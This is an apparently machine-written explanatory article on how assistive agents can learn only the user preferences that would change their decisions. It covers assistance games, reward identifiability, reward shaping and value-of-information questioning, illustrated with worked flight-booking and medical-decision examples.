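# Learning only the human preferences that an assistive agent's decisions depend on

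## Background: how an assistant comes to know what its user wants

An assistive agent is a program or robot that acts to satisfy a particular person's preferences while knowing only some of them. A travel assistant may have to book a flight without knowing how much its user dislikes an early start. A household robot may have to clear a table without knowing which of the papers on it still matter. In selective preference learning, the agent works out which unknown preferences could change what it does, learns those by asking or by inferring them from the person's behaviour, and does not try to learn the rest.

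Ha and Haddawy (2013), in *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models*, give the example of a holiday planner whose user wants to escape the Wisconsin winter. The user can easily say that the place should be warm and tropical with good diving, and that the journey should be short and cheap. Those wishes already eliminate many packages. The planner may never need to ask how much extra travel the user would accept for better diving. If it does, it can choose its question based on the remaining packages.

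### States, actions and rewards

The standard model for decisions that unfold over time is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, each describing the world at one moment (the table is dirty, the dishwasher is full), and a set of actions. For every state and action, it gives the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A reward function r(s, a) measures how much the user values the agent taking action a in state s. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and its return is the total reward the agent can expect from following it. Later rewards usually count for less, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

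A second way of writing the return matters a good deal for selective learning. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, describe a policy by its visit frequencies. The frequency f(s, a) is the total discounted probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a there. The return is the sum of r(s, a) × f(s, a) over all states and actions. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a robot is certain to wipe the table exactly twice, at step 0 and step 2. The frequency of wiping is 1 + 0.81 = 1.81, and if the user values each wipe at 10, wiping contributes 18.1 to the return. An action that the policy never takes has frequency zero, so how much the user values it has no effect on that policy's return. It can still matter when the agent compares this policy with another one that does take the action.

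The reward function differs in kind from the rest of the model. In *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) argues that with enough data an agent can learn how the environment behaves, but no amount of such data determines the goal unless the agent also assumes something about how goals affect behaviour. A robot can learn from experience that dropped cups break, but that experience alone does not show whether the user minds. Regan and Boutilier add that the dynamics of a domain often stay much the same from one user to the next while rewards vary, so a designer generally cannot specify rewards in advance.

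### Why nobody can specify everything

Suppose a holiday is described by ten yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the flight is direct and whether the room has a sea view. There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible holidays, which form 523,776 pairs. A user who compared one pair every ten seconds would need about 1,455 hours to compare them all. If the user's answers are consistent, a good sorting procedure can skip most pairs, but even the best procedure needs roughly 8,800 comparisons in the worst case. The agent then has only a ranking, which doesn't show how much better one holiday is than the next. It needs that information when outcomes are uncertain and it must weigh a likely decent trip against an unlikely superb one.

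The usual way to reduce the number of values is to assume that a holiday's value is the sum of separate weights for its attributes, so that ten numbers replace 1,024. This assumption may be false for a given user. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, state that it holds exactly when the user is indifferent between any two gambles that give each individual attribute the same chances. For example, one coin toss might decide between a holiday with both a warm sea and a diving boat and a holiday with neither, while another decides between the warm sea alone and the boat alone. Each attribute has a one-half chance in both gambles, so a user with additive preferences would be indifferent between them. A diver who wants a boat only when the sea is warm would prefer the first gamble, because in the second she never gets both.

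Ha and Haddawy give an example with two attributes in which the assumption can favor the wrong plan. The first plan scores 1 on one attribute and 0 on the other, and each attribute is equally likely to get the 1. The second plan does the same half of the time and otherwise scores 1/3 on both. The first plan has the higher average on each attribute, 1/2 against 5/12, so any user whose utility is additive should prefer it. But if the user's utility is the product of the two scores, because a zero on either attribute ruins the trip, the first plan has an expected utility of 0 and the second has 1/18.

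Weaker assumptions require more questions. If the user's attitude to gambles on each attribute does not depend on the levels of the others, Ha and Haddawy's general formula has one constant for every non-empty combination of attributes, or 1,023 for ten attributes. Braziunas and Boutilier prefer an intermediate assumption, generalised additive independence, in which utility is a sum of terms that each depend on a small group of attributes, and the groups may overlap. Five separate pairs of yes-or-no attributes would need twenty numbers, four for each pair, and the warm sea and the boat could form one of the pairs.

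People struggle to give even a short list of numbers describing their preferences. Braziunas and Boutilier note that people have trouble considering more than five or six attributes at once, and Regan and Boutilier note that people find it extremely difficult to quantify the strength of their preferences precisely. When decisions play out over time, a user may also call a state good either because it is pleasant in itself or because it leads to a pleasant state, and only the first belongs in the reward function.

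The agent seldom needs the full list. Regan and Boutilier tested a questioning method on a small simulated problem, allocating computing resources to two servers, with 900 combinations of state and action. After 200 questions, the loss from the method's policy had fallen almost to zero, and on average the questions had covered only about 12% of the combinations. The simulated respondents never made mistakes, and the problem's structure let one answer apply to many combinations, so the percentage may not hold in a household.

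### Belief and feasible set

An agent that stops learning before it fully knows its user's preferences needs a way to represent what it does not know. One way is a belief over rewards, which assigns probabilities to the reward functions the user might have. Chajewska (2013), in *Utilities as Random Variables*, observes that decision theory traditionally leaves out uncertainty about utility, and proposes treating a person's utility for an outcome as a random variable. Chajewska's method learns the probabilities from a database of other people's partly elicited utility functions, assuming that the population falls into subgroups with similar tastes. It therefore requires far fewer questions for each new person.

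The other representation is a feasible set, which contains all reward functions consistent with the answers so far but assigns them no probabilities. Suppose a travel assistant must choose between two flights, one of which is four hours shorter but costs £120 more. The shorter flight is the better choice if the user values an hour at more than £30. If the assistant knows only that she values an hour at between £0 and £100, the feasible set is that whole range. The assistant can then compute that the shorter flight could be at most £120 worse than the longer one, and the longer flight at most £280 worse than the shorter one. If it also believes that every value in the range is equally likely, it can compute that the shorter flight is £80 better on average. Suppose the user then says she would pay £80 to save two hours. The feasible set shrinks to £40 and above, where the shorter flight is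 always better, so the assistant can book it without learning exactly how much she values an hour.

Which representation works better depends on what information the agent has. A belief needs a starting distribution, and a bad one skews every later decision. A feasible set avoids this problem and supports guarantees about the largest possible loss, but it handles mistaken answers poorly. If the user answered in haste and an hour is really worth £25 to her, the set now excludes the true value, and no later answer can restore it. A belief that allows for mistakes would keep some probability on the lower values. Regan and Boutilier acknowledge that their own method does not yet handle noisy answers and name this as an extension.

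### Asking and watching

One of the two ways an agent gets information is by asking the user, with a query such as a comparison, a rating or a request for permission. Questions take up the user's time, so a good agent weighs that time against the value of information, which is how much it expects the answer to improve its decision.

An assistant can also learn what its user wants by watching. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent infers a reward function from behaviour by looking for rewards under which the person's actions would make sense. Behaviour alone doesn't determine the reward function. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2020), the host Daniel Filan pointed out to the researcher Rohin Shah that a person who pursues one set of preferences perfectly looks just like a person who pursues the opposite set as badly as possible. Shah agreed that this is a real problem without additional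 assumptions. The usual assumption is that people act roughly in their own interest, but this leads to other errors. Hadfield-Menell imagines a coffee robot whose user mostly orders rich drinks but sometimes orders a light one to stay within a weekly calorie budget. The robot has no representation of the budget, so it classifies the light orders as mistakes and starts making only rich drinks, which defeats the user's plan.

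The agent can also learn from what people did before it arrived. A neat row of shoes at the door is evidence that somebody wanted them that way, because someone had to line them up. Shah recommends this source in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World* because existing methods need a lot of expensive human feedback to learn even simple tasks.

### The assistance game

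An assistance game models a person and an agent together. They share one reward function, which only the person knows at the start. On AXRP (2021), Dylan Hadfield-Menell explained that the big difference between them is their information, and that the agent has to learn about the goal through their interaction.

The model has two main sources. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, define a hidden-goal MDP. A person picks a goal from a finite set, such as a dish to cook or a computer folder to open. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the person does, but not the goal. The two take turns, and the assistant tries to maximise the total reward from the person's point of view. The person's policy is a fixed part of the environment and need not be optimal. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse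 Reinforcement Learning*, make the person a second player who also chooses a policy. The person observes a parameter θ that represents her preferences, but the robot does not. After each joint action, both receive the same reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The robot maximises the person's reward without adopting her tastes, so learning that she wants coffee gives it no reason to want coffee itself.

A robot could instead learn the reward function first and act on it afterwards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this is in general worse if the person, during the learning phase, simply does what is best for herself as though no robot existed. In their example, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items, in any mixture, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ = 0.52 and the robot initially gives every value of θ the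 same probability. She makes two paperclips, which are worth 1.04 to her, because one of each would be worth only 1. The robot can conclude only that θ is above 0.5. The average of the remaining values is 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to her, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. If she had made one of each, and the robot had understood this as a sign that she was nearly indifferent, she would have given up 0.04 and gained 3.2. In an assistance game, choosing and interpreting such a signal is part of the problem that both players solve, and the signal works only if the robot interprets it as she meant it.

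Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, draw a similar contrast with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common way to train chat assistants. In that method, people rate a model's answers, and training then pushes the model towards answers that would rate highly. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that training on ratings of single answers discourages the assistant from asking what the user meant. An agent in an assistance game is rewarded according to the user's actual goal, so it benefits from asking whenever the answer would improve its help enough to justify the question.

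Computing the assistant's best policy is hard. Fern and colleagues prove that finding the best policy in a hidden-goal MDP is PSPACE-complete even if actions have entirely predictable effects, which in practice means that nobody knows an efficient general method. They also point out that the cases in their proof are pathological, because the person's actions reveal almost nothing until the end. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simplify the problem by showing that the robot needs only the current state and its belief about θ, not the full history, to act optimally. Experiments still stayed tiny for years. Laidlaw and colleagues say that earlier work used fewer than 20 possible goals, while their own house-building game in Minecraft has more than 10^400. With a simulated builder, their assistant cut the builder's actions from about 200 to 158 while the finished share of the house rose from 71%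 to 80%. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues present what they describe as the first provably efficient learning algorithms for games that repeat many times.

Two assumptions are questionable. The first is that both players know the initial probabilities. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) follows earlier work in assuming this so that the human can compute what the robot believes at any moment, which few users could do. The second is that the human knows her own reward function, which she may not. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a person who discovers what she likes by trying things. A robot that assumes she already knows would mistake each experiment for a settled preference.

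### Two meanings of "partial preference"

That last difficulty relates to an ambiguity in the literature. In selective preference learning, the agent's knowledge is partial, though the user's preferences may not be. The user may have a definite view about aisle seats that the agent has never learned but could learn by asking one question.

Stuart Armstrong uses the phrase for a property of the person's own preferences. In *Partial preferences and models* he divides the variables that describe the world into a foreground, which the person is thinking about, and a background, which she is not. A partial preference is the judgement that one setting of the foreground is better than another for every setting of the background that her mental model covers. For someone deciding whether to walk or run home, tiredness and how running looks are in the foreground, while Sweden's GDP and the distance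 to the Voyager 2 probe are in the background. Armstrong has since marked this formal model as obsolete and replaced it with a preorder, a more general ranking that may leave some pairs of options unranked.

An agent can fill a gap in its knowledge by asking more questions. But if the person's preference itself doesn't extend beyond her mental model, there may be no answer yet to find, and she may make one up on the spot. Armstrong's example also shows that the variables an agent sets aside as irrelevant stay irrelevant only within a reasonable range. Voyager 2 would affect how fast the walker went home if it were about to land on her head.

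## What makes a preference relevant to a decision

Whether a preference could change what the agent does depends on the feasible set of reward functions and the set of policies the agent can carry out. A preference is decision-relevant if the feasible set contains two reward functions that differ only in that preference, and no available policy is best under both. If there is no such pair, then ties aside, an agent that knew everything else about the user would make the same choice whatever she said about that preference.

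A test that compares only feasible reward functions that "differ only in that preference" can miss preferences that are linked. Suppose the agent knows that the user values legroom equally on the outward and return flights, but not how much she values it. Then no two feasible reward functions differ only in the value of legroom on one of the flights, so the test would miss both preferences even if together they determine which airline is better. The agent has to treat them as one preference.

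### Whether to pay for the nonstop flight

Suppose a nonstop flight costs £80 more than a flight with one stop. The user values avoiding the stop at £20, £60 or £200, and the agent gives each value a probability of one third. After the extra fare, the nonstop flight is £60 worse for her, £20 worse or £120 better. The better choice depends only on whether she values avoiding the stop at more than £80. If the agent learned that the value was £20 rather than £60, it would know more about her preferences but would still book the flight with a stop.

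How much she cares about the view from her hotel room does not matter, because both flights take her to the same hotel on the same day. A question about hotels could still help indirectly if people who pay for better rooms also tend to pay to avoid stops, but the example assumes that they don't.

The fare difference determines which values the agent has to tell apart, even though the user's tastes are the same in every row of this table:

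| Extra fare for nonstop | Best if she values it at £20 | Best at £60 | Best at £200 | What the agent needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | nonstop | nonstop | nonstop | nothing |
| £40 | one stop | nonstop | nonstop | whether the value is £20 |
| £80 | one stop | one stop | nonstop | whether the value is £200 |
| £250 | one stop | one stop | one stop | nothing |

Relevance also depends on the dynamics. Suppose one traveller in ten misses the connection and spends a night at the airport. The user would pay somewhere between £0 and £500 to avoid such a night. If avoiding the stop itself is worth £60 to her and avoiding the night £300, the nonstop flight is worth an extra £60 + £30 = £90, and the agent should book it. If avoiding the night is worth only £100, the total is £70 and the agent should not, so her feelings about airport nights are relevant. If only one traveller in a hundred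 missed the connection, those feelings would add at most £5, too little to change the choice at any of the three values.

Whether a preference is relevant also depends on what the agent already knows. If it finds a receipt showing that she recently paid £150 extra to avoid a similar stop, only the £200 value remains possible, so the agent doesn't need to ask. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) applies a looser version of this idea to an assistant that decides for itself when to step in. The system describes users by five recurring dimensions of preference, only some of which may be relevant during a given activity. The assistant has to identify the relevant dimensions and the user's position on each. It uses the user's feedback to adjust how much attention it gives each dimension, but it doesn't compute which answers would change its choice.

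The formal test compares choices made with full knowledge, so it can miss a preference that matters only while another stays unknown. Suppose the nonstop flight lands at a more distant airport, which the user either doesn't mind or would pay £30 to avoid. If the agent knew how much she valued avoiding the stop, the airport would never change its choice, because the nonstop flight would already be worse by £60 or £20, or better by £120, and subtracting £30 reverses none of these. If the agent has to book without knowing, it uses the average value of avoiding the stop, about £93. The nonstop flight is then about £13 better if she doesn't mind the airport and £17 worse if she does. An agent that expects to leave one preference unlearned should therefore test whether the others would change the choice it makes without knowing that one. Whether an answer is worth the trouble of asking is a separate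 calculation.

### Decisions that unfold over time

For a robot that acts over many steps, the options are whole policies, and the agent compares their returns. If rewards belong to states, the return of policy π is G(π) = Σ f_π(s) × r(s), with visit frequencies f as before. The rewards come from the user and are the same for both policies, so the agent can subtract one sum from the other term by term:

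G(π₁) − G(π₂) = Σ [f₁(s) − f₂(s)] × r(s)

If both policies visit a state equally often, the bracket for that state is zero, so its reward does not affect the comparison, however large or uncertain that reward is.

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot that collects food for a person in a small grid of squares. The robot has four moves. It doesn't know which foods she likes, but it can ask her to rate them. Only two policies could be best. Both collect the cherry and neither collects the pear, so the robot only has to learn about the apple and the corn. This takes two questions, whereas a method that tried to learn every reward equally well would ask four.

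Suppose that the discount factor is 0.9, that both routes pass the cherry at step 1, and that one route ends at the apple and the other at the corn, each at step 3. The cherry's reward cancels, and the difference in return is 0.729 × (r(apple) − r(corn)). The robot needs only the difference between the two rewards, since adding 5 to each would change nothing. If the route to the corn instead reaches the cherry one step later, the cherry's frequencies are 0.9 and 0.81, and 0.09 of its reward stays in the difference. A cherry worth between 0 and 10 could then tip the choice, but only if the corn were worth more than the apple by no more than about 1.2. Discounting makes exact cancellation rarer than it first appears, though the share of the reward that remains is often small.

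An agent can safely ignore a state's reward when all the policies that might be best visit that state equally often. It isn't enough for the reward to cancel between two policies if a third might be better than both. If the pear were within reach and might be worth more than everything on the other two routes, the agent would also have to consider a route to the pear, and the pear's value would matter. Similarly, whether the user minds a moved vase matters only if some route the robot might take would move it. This is somewhat circular, because the agent needs to know which policies might be best to tell which rewards matter, but which policies might be best depends on the possible rewards.

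### Changes to the reward that never change the best policy

Some differences between reward functions do not affect the ranking of policies in any environment, so an agent never needs to ask about them. For example, multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number and leaves the policies in the same order, just as the flight decision is the same in pounds or pence.

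Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified another change to the reward that preserves the ranking of policies, called potential-based shaping. A designer assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor. When the discounted rewards are summed, the potential added on entering each state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it. After n moves, the additions sum to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), and the first term shrinks to zero as n grows. Shaping therefore subtracts Φ(s₀) from the total discounted reward of every policy that starts in s₀, so their ranking does not change.

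Suppose a robot moves between a kitchen with a potential of 0 and a hall with a potential of 5, and γ is 0.9. Going from the kitchen to the hall adds 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 to its reward. Going back subtracts 5 one step later, which discounting reduces to 4.5, so the robot gains nothing by going back and forth. If a designer instead gave it a reward of 5 each time it entered the hall, it could keep collecting reward this way. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known bugs in reward shaping to added rewards that do not come from a potential.

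The cancellation can fail when a task ends. If the robot's task ends as soon as it enters the dining room, the route there earns an extra 4.5 + 0.9 × 4 = 8.1 that staying in the kitchen would not, and no later step cancels it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard remedy of setting the potential to zero in every state where the task can end. The final move then earns −5 instead of 4, and the total returns to zero.

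Ng and colleagues also prove that any other additive change may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. When the environment is known, more differences between reward functions are harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that in a fixed environment, two reward functions rank all policies alike exactly when they differ only by scaling, shaping and S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. If a taxi is as likely to be early as late, a reward of 10 for early and 0 for late has the same effect as a reward of 5 either way. In a city where taxis are late nine times in ten, the averages would be 1 and 5, so the two rewards would no longer be equivalent. This is one reason rewards learned in one place can fail in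 another.

If the agent needs only the best policy and not the full ranking of policies, it can ignore even more about the person's preferences. Under Skalse and Abate's condition, the rewards for inferior actions can change by any amount, as long as the set of best actions stays the same.

Because so many reward functions are equivalent, the numerical distance between a learned reward function and the true one is a poor guide to the harm of using the learned one. Skalse and Abate note that a reward function and a large multiple of it can be arbitrarily far apart and still rank all policies the same way. They also note that a tiny reward function and its negative are close together but rank policies in opposite orders. Their STARC metrics remove differences due to shaping, redistribution and scale, then measure what is left. In a fixed environment, a small STARC distance is necessary and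 sufficient for low worst-case regret.

### Ambiguity that matters for one use and not for another

A reward function is partially identifiable when several reward functions would fit the data equally well, however much the agent collected. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a condition for when this ambiguity is harmless. Let f(R) be the data that a user with reward function R would produce, and let g(R) be what the agent wants to compute from R, such as a best policy. The ambiguity is harmless if any two reward functions with the same f also have the same g.

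Suppose the travel assistant sees the user turn down the nonstop flight when it costs £80 more. Avoiding the stop could be worth £20 or £60 to her, and watching her make the same choice a thousand times would not reveal which. If the assistant has to book a flight with the same fares next month, it doesn't need to know, because she would turn down the nonstop flight at either value. If the extra fare drops to £40, the assistant could book the wrong flight, because she would want the nonstop only if avoiding the stop is worth £60 to her.

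Even knowing the best policy exactly may not be enough. If the user always takes the 9 a.m. train, the assistant knows what to book, but if that train sells out, it doesn't know how she ranks the others. Skalse and Abate prove that, except in an environment with one state and two actions, some reward functions have all the same best policies but rank the rest differently. Skalse and colleagues suggest preserving the whole ranking because learning algorithms often fail to find the best policy, and an agent that uses another one needs to know how good it is.

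If a user always picks the better of two trips, her choices show which one she prefers but not by how much. Suppose she prefers a superb trip to a decent one and a decent one to none. She might value the decent trip at 90% of the superb one or at 10%, so the agent cannot tell whether she would trade it for an even chance of the superb one or no trip. Skalse and colleagues find that such noiseless comparisons can be too ambiguous for computing the best policy when outcomes are uncertain. Occasional mistakes can reveal how much more she values one trip if they follow Boltzmann noise, a common model in which people err more often when two options are close in value. On one standard scale, a user who picks the better trip 73% of the time values it 1 unit more, and one who picks it 95% of the time values it about 3 units more. These estimates are only as reliable as the model, which Skalse and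 colleagues acknowledge real people rarely fit, and they require the agent to see each comparison many times.

An agent that only imitates a person needs to know very little about her preferences. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that, if she chooses with this kind of noise and plans ahead in the matching way, the logarithm of each action's observed probability is a reward function that reproduces her behaviour. If she takes tea four days in five and coffee otherwise, the rewards are log 0.8 for tea and log 0.2 for coffee. Those numbers are enough for an assistant that only has to fetch her usual drink. But she may take tea only because the coffee machine is at the far end of the corridor, and an assistant that could move the machine would need to know her reason.

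Researchers often measure ambiguity without considering what the learned reward will be used for. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), for example, measures it by the volume of the feasible set. This can be misleading for a single booking. If avoiding the stop is worth somewhere between £100 and £1,000 to the user, the range is wide, but paying £80 to avoid it is clearly worthwhile. A range of £70 to £90 is much narrower but doesn't settle the choice. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) instead follows the same order as Skalse and colleagues, first describing the rewards that comparisons cannot distinguish and then examining which guarantees still hold.

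Skalse and colleagues' condition gives only a yes or a no. A single reward function that calls for another policy makes the data insufficient, even if following the wrong policy would cost almost nothing. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, replace it with a number. For each use they define the outputs x that the agent could choose and a loss L(r, x), which is how much output x would cost if r were the true reward function. The agent picks the output whose worst-case loss over the feasible set is smallest. They call this smallest worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the feedback for that use:

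uninformativeness = min over x of [max over feasible r of L(r, x)]

Before the travel assistant asks anything, booking the nonstop flight could lose up to £60, and booking the flight with a stop could lose up to £120. If it must commit to one flight, the uninformativeness of what it knows is £60. Suppose the user then says that avoiding the stop is worth less than £100 to her. Her value must then be £20 or £60. The flight with a stop is best in both cases, so the uninformativeness for booking falls to zero. If the assistant instead had to report her value as a number, with a loss equal to its error, its safest report would be £40. That report could still be wrong by £20, and £40 is not one of her possible values. Lazzati and Metelli prove more generally that the safest estimate of a reward may lie outside the feasible set.

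They also built an algorithm, Rob-ReL, that estimates how much a user prefers one policy to another. It computes the largest and smallest differences in return consistent with the user's feedback and reports the midpoint, so the worst possible error is half the range. In a simulated test, a user called Alice valued three kinds of object on a road, and her true preference for always steering right over always steering left was 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the possible differences ran from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm reported 0.2, with a possible error of 0.82. A range entirely above zero, however wide, would have shown that Alice preferred steering right, but this one included negative values too, so the feedback did not settle which policy she preferred.

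### Irrelevant and nearly irrelevant preferences

A preference is irrelevant to a decision if learning it could not change the choice. It is nearly irrelevant if learning it could change the choice but the user would lose little from the wrong one. Lazzati and Metelli give an example with three actions and two possible reward functions. Under one, the actions are worth 1, 0 and 0. Under the other, they are worth 1 − Δ, 1 and 0, where Δ is a small number. The best action differs, so Skalse and colleagues' condition fails, but an agent that always takes the first action loses at most Δ. Lazzati and Metelli mistakenly add that choosing each of the first two actions half the time would be better still. Under the first reward function, that would lose 0.5 on average, which is more than Δ.

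Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent may be quite unsure which of several policies is best, but has little reason to find out if their returns are similar. An agent that chose its questions only to identify the best policy could use most of them to distinguish between policies with nearly equal returns.

An agent can ignore an irrelevant preference without knowing how much a question burdens the user. To ignore a nearly irrelevant one, it has to decide how small a loss is acceptable. It can't decide this from the reward values alone, because multiplying them all by 100 changes no choice but turns a loss of 0.1 into a loss of 10. Skalse and Abate compare the loss with the gap in reward between the best and worst policies. An assistant that measures loss in money can compare it with the value of the user's time.

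The number of decisions a preference affects also matters. If the user values avoiding a stop at either £78 or £83, booking the nonstop flight for an extra £80 loses her at most £2, which hardly justifies asking her which value is right. Over 200 similar trips, the same mistake could cost her £400.

A preference can also matter when it is unlikely to change the choice. Suppose the agent is almost sure that avoiding the stop is worth £20 to the user, but there is a one in a thousand chance that a medical condition makes it worth £50,000. On average, the nonstop flight is worth about £70 more to her, so the agent would still book the one with a stop. The expected loss from not knowing about the condition is about £50, far more than the £2 at stake for the user whose value is £78 or £83.

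## Choosing which question to ask

When several preferences could change an agent's choice, the agent has to decide which to ask about first and whether any of the answers would be worth the user's time. If it has a belief over rewards, it can make both decisions by calculating how much each answer would improve its choice.

### The value of an answer

Howard (1966), in *Information Value Theory*, considers the probabilities in a decision together with what is at stake, and uses both to put a number on the removal or reduction of an uncertainty. For an agent that can ask before it chooses, the number is

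value of information = expected value of the best choice after the answer − expected value of the best choice now

In the flight example, the nonstop flight costs £80 more, and avoiding the stop is equally likely to be worth £20, £60 or £200. The nonstop flight is therefore £13.33 better on average, so an agent that had to choose now would book it.

Suppose the agent first asks whether avoiding the stop is worth more than £80 to her. She says yes one time in three, and the agent then books the nonstop flight, which is £120 better for her. Otherwise it books the flight with a stop. On average she is £40 better off than if the agent always booked the flight with a stop, so the answer is worth £40 − £13.33 = £26.67.

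Asking whether avoiding the stop is worth more than £40 helps less. If she says no, the value is £20, and the agent books the flight with a stop. If she says yes, £60 and £200 are both still possible, and the agent books the nonstop flight because it is £50 better on average. If the value is £60, she overpays by £20. The average gain is two-thirds of £50, or £33.33, which is £20 more than without asking.

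Information gain is the same for both questions. It is the expected fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Each question has a one-third chance of one answer and a two-thirds chance of the other, so each gives 0.918 bits. A question about the hotel room, with even odds of a yes, gives more information than either, but the answer would not help the agent choose a flight because both flights lead to the same hotel.

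| Question | Information gain | Average result after the answer | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is avoiding the stop worth more than £80? | 0.918 bits | £40.00 | £26.67 |
| Is it worth more than £40? | 0.918 bits | £33.33 | £20.00 |
| Exactly how much is it worth? | 1.585 bits | £40.00 | £26.67 |
| Do you care about the view from your room? | 1 bit | £13.33 | £0 |

The exact figure is worth no more than a yes-or-no answer about £80, although it carries far more information. If the extra fare fell to £40, the information gains would all stay the same, but the question about £80 would be worth nothing and the one about £40 would be worth £6.67. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, object to choosing questions by information gain because often only a small part of what an agent could learn affects its decision.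 They acknowledge that information gain is often easier to compute.

A question is worth less if the user might answer it wrongly. If she gives the wrong answer to the question about £80 one time in ten, and the agent allows for this, the answer is worth £20 instead of £26.67. If she is wrong four times in ten, it is worth nothing, because the agent would do just as well booking the nonstop flight whatever she said.

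Counting in pounds assumes that the user is risk-neutral, so that an even chance of £100 or nothing is worth £50 to her. For other users, *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes how much an answer increases expected utility from the most the user should pay for it. When attitudes to risk matter, the paper advises against using the increase in expected utility to compare information across different decisions.

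### Why free information does not hurt

An agent can always ignore an answer and do what it would have done anyway. Its best use of the answer must therefore be at least as good, on average, as not having asked. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, presents a short proof that I. J. Good published in 1967. Let g(k, j) be the probability of answer k multiplied by the expected value of choice j after that answer. An agent that asks first can pick the best j separately for each k, while an agent that chooses now must pick one j for all of them:

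Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j)

For the question about £80, the nonstop flight contributes £40 if she says yes and −£26.67 if she says no, and the flight with a stop contributes zero either way. The left side is 40 + 0 = 40, and the right side is 40 − 26.67 = 13.33. The two sides are equal only if a single choice is best after every answer. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to two precedents for Good's result, a 1931 argument by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

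Skyrms makes the conditions explicit. The agent must revise its probabilities correctly, then choose the best option under them, and know in advance that it will do both. Asking must also leave the options unchanged. Skyrms illustrates a failure of this condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it. A travel assistant risks losing an option while it waits for a reply. If the nonstop flight has more than a two-thirds chance of selling out before the user answers, the assistant does better to book it at once.

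### When to stop asking

If answering takes time that the user values at £5, the question about £80 leaves a net gain of £21.67. The agent should ask only that question, since nothing else she could say about the stop would change the booking. If she values the time at £30, the agent should ask nothing.

Suppose the agent asked about £40 instead and heard yes. Learning whether the value is £60 or £200 would now be worth £10, because half the time it would save her £20. The agent should ask again if a question costs £5 but not if it costs £12.

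The agent can also calculate the most that all further questions could be worth together. If it booked the nonstop flight now, it would lose £60, £20 or nothing compared with the best choice, an average of £26.67. No series of questions could improve the decision by more than this expected loss, so the agent can stop asking once the loss is below the cost of a single question.

In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (2000), Chajewska, Koller and Parr built a complete questioning method on these calculations and tested it on a medical decision. A pregnant woman can have one of two tests for chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome, or neither. Both tests increase the risk of miscarriage, and the riskier one is more accurate and available earlier. She must also decide whether to end the pregnancy. Doctors had recommended testing to all women over 35, but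 the best choice in the model depended considerably on how a woman felt about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome.

The method first uses other women's answers to estimate probabilities for how women value the model's 108 outcomes. At each step it finds the best strategy given the current probabilities and calculates the expected loss from asking no more questions. If the loss is below a chosen threshold, it recommends the strategy. Otherwise it asks the question with the highest value of information, updates the probabilities and repeats the step.

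Each question is a standard gamble. The woman chooses between one outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst outcome otherwise. If the best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0, the gamble has an expected utility of p, so her choice shows whether the certain outcome's utility is above or below p.

Since p can be any number between 0 and 1, there are infinitely many possible questions. Chajewska and colleagues prove that, if a woman's utilities for different outcomes are independent, the most valuable p to ask about for an outcome is one where two strategies have equal expected utility, so the agent can ignore every other value. In the flight example, £80 is such a point, because a user who valued avoiding the stop at exactly £80 would be equally well off on either flight.

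The method was tested on the recorded utilities of 51 women, with starting probabilities estimated from four-fifths of them and answers simulated for the rest. With a looser threshold, it asked 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the mother's age, and the average loss was 0.01 to 0.04 on the scale from 0 to 1. With a stricter threshold, it asked 5.9 to 9.0 questions on average, and the average loss was 0.001 to 0.015. The largest loss was 0.28 with the looser threshold and 0.087 with the stricter one, so the looser threshold gave at least one woman a recommendation far worse than her best option.

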